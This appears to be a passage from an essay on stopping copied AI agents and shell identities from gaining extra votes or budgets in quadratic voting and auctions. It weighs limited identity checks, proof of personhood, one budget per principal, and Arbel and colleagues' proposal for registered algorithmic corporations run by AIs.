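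One such combination is to check only the identities that could have changed the result. Conitzer develops this approach in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*. For example, a vote of 60 to 40 stands if 41 of the winning votes came from different people, so the other 59 votes need no check. In the two-item auction, the auctioneer would only have to check whether the two winning names belonged to different bidders.

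Proof that a person exists does not show who controls their vote. An owner who pays three people to lend their names can again turn 100 credits into 20 quadratic votes. Requiring this proof may also deny a vote to people without the right documents or devices.

The issuer of personal identities has great power because it decides who counts as a person. It can refuse people, delay their renewals or create spare identities for its allies. Creating spare identities is probably the hardest of these abuses to detect, since each one passes every later check. Competing issuers would each have less power, but a person could then collect an identity from each one unless the issuers compared their records, which would reduce privacy somewhat.

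### One budget per principal

Tomašev and colleagues' rule of one budget per user can be extended to votes and bids if the mechanism combines those from all of a principal's agents before applying its formula. Four agents that cast five quadratic votes each would then spend 400 credits on their combined 20 votes, instead of 100 credits at 25 each. In the two-item auction, the bidder would pay 10 however many names it used. Much like Gurney and Morstatter's licensing rule, this treats copies as extra capacity belonging to an existing participant.

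The designer has to know which agents belong to whom, and owners have good reason to hide this. The rule also doesn't clearly cover an agent that serves several principals or none. Companies can create subsidiaries almost as easily as they can copy agents. Whoever keeps the list of owners can give a firm ten budgets by counting ten subsidiaries as separate principals, or leave a group of real competitors with one budget to share by counting them as a single principal.

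### A company for agents to run

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form that would keep such a list. Agents would act through algorithmic corporations, or A-corps, which humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose its owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

The purpose is to solve two identification problems. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another, so that a penalty falls on the agent whose goals caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues think thick identity is necessary because owners cannot supervise every decision that capable agents make.

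When an A-corp forms, an AI manager receives a secret digital key and can use it to issue tokens with limited powers. In the paper's example, an assistant makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. One copy's token lets it inspect the network settings, and another's lets it spend up to \$100. A bank or seller checks the token against a public registry and does not need to know how many copies exist. Courts would treat anything done with a valid token as an act of the A-corp.

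Copying then brings in no new money, because all the copies share the A-corp's assets. The manager has a reason to give broad powers only to copies that share its goals, because any other copy could spend the assets on different goals. A manager that misjudges this will eventually run out of money. Arbel and colleagues predict that these pressures will turn each A-corp into something that acts like a single agent. They offer no experiment to support this. A badly run A-corp could also do a lot of harm before it went bankrupt.

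The scheme does not stop an owner from registering a second A-corp to bid under a second name in an auction. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and capital would cost money, and that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T would not get an extra vote or budget for each subsidiary. If a mechanism does give something to each A-corp, the cost of registering one has to rise with the value of what it receives.

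Disclosing owners is better protection, because an auctioneer could then treat all A-corps with the same owner as one bidder. But in ordinary dealings, an A-corp would not have to reveal its owner to the other party, much as a shop does not learn everything about a customer who pays by credit card. The registry would need a way to confirm that two bidders share an owner, perhaps without naming that owner.

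Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, dishonest agents can forge credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are trading with. They therefore want the law eventually to require agents to register and businesses to check that they have, with penalties for either if they fail to comply.

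This would give the registry a great deal of control, because an agent that it refused to register could not lawfully buy the compute it needs to run. Within each A-corp, the AI that holds the key can spend the assets and settle lawsuits, and it has no legal remedy if it shares the key with the wrong agent. The human owner can still withdraw the assets and close the company.

Arbel and colleagues also consider the objection that A-corps could grow rich and leave humans with little power. They answer that without A-corps, the gains from automation might go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps or tie their permitted size to a record of good behaviour. Those controls depend on voters and legislators staying independent of A-corps and their owners, which may become harder as A-corps grow richer.

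Agents would also trade across borders, so Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's A-corps if they meet minimum standards. No single government could then shut an agent out of every market. But an owner who wanted many identities could register them wherever the checks were weakest, and every auction or vote that accepted them would depend on those checks.
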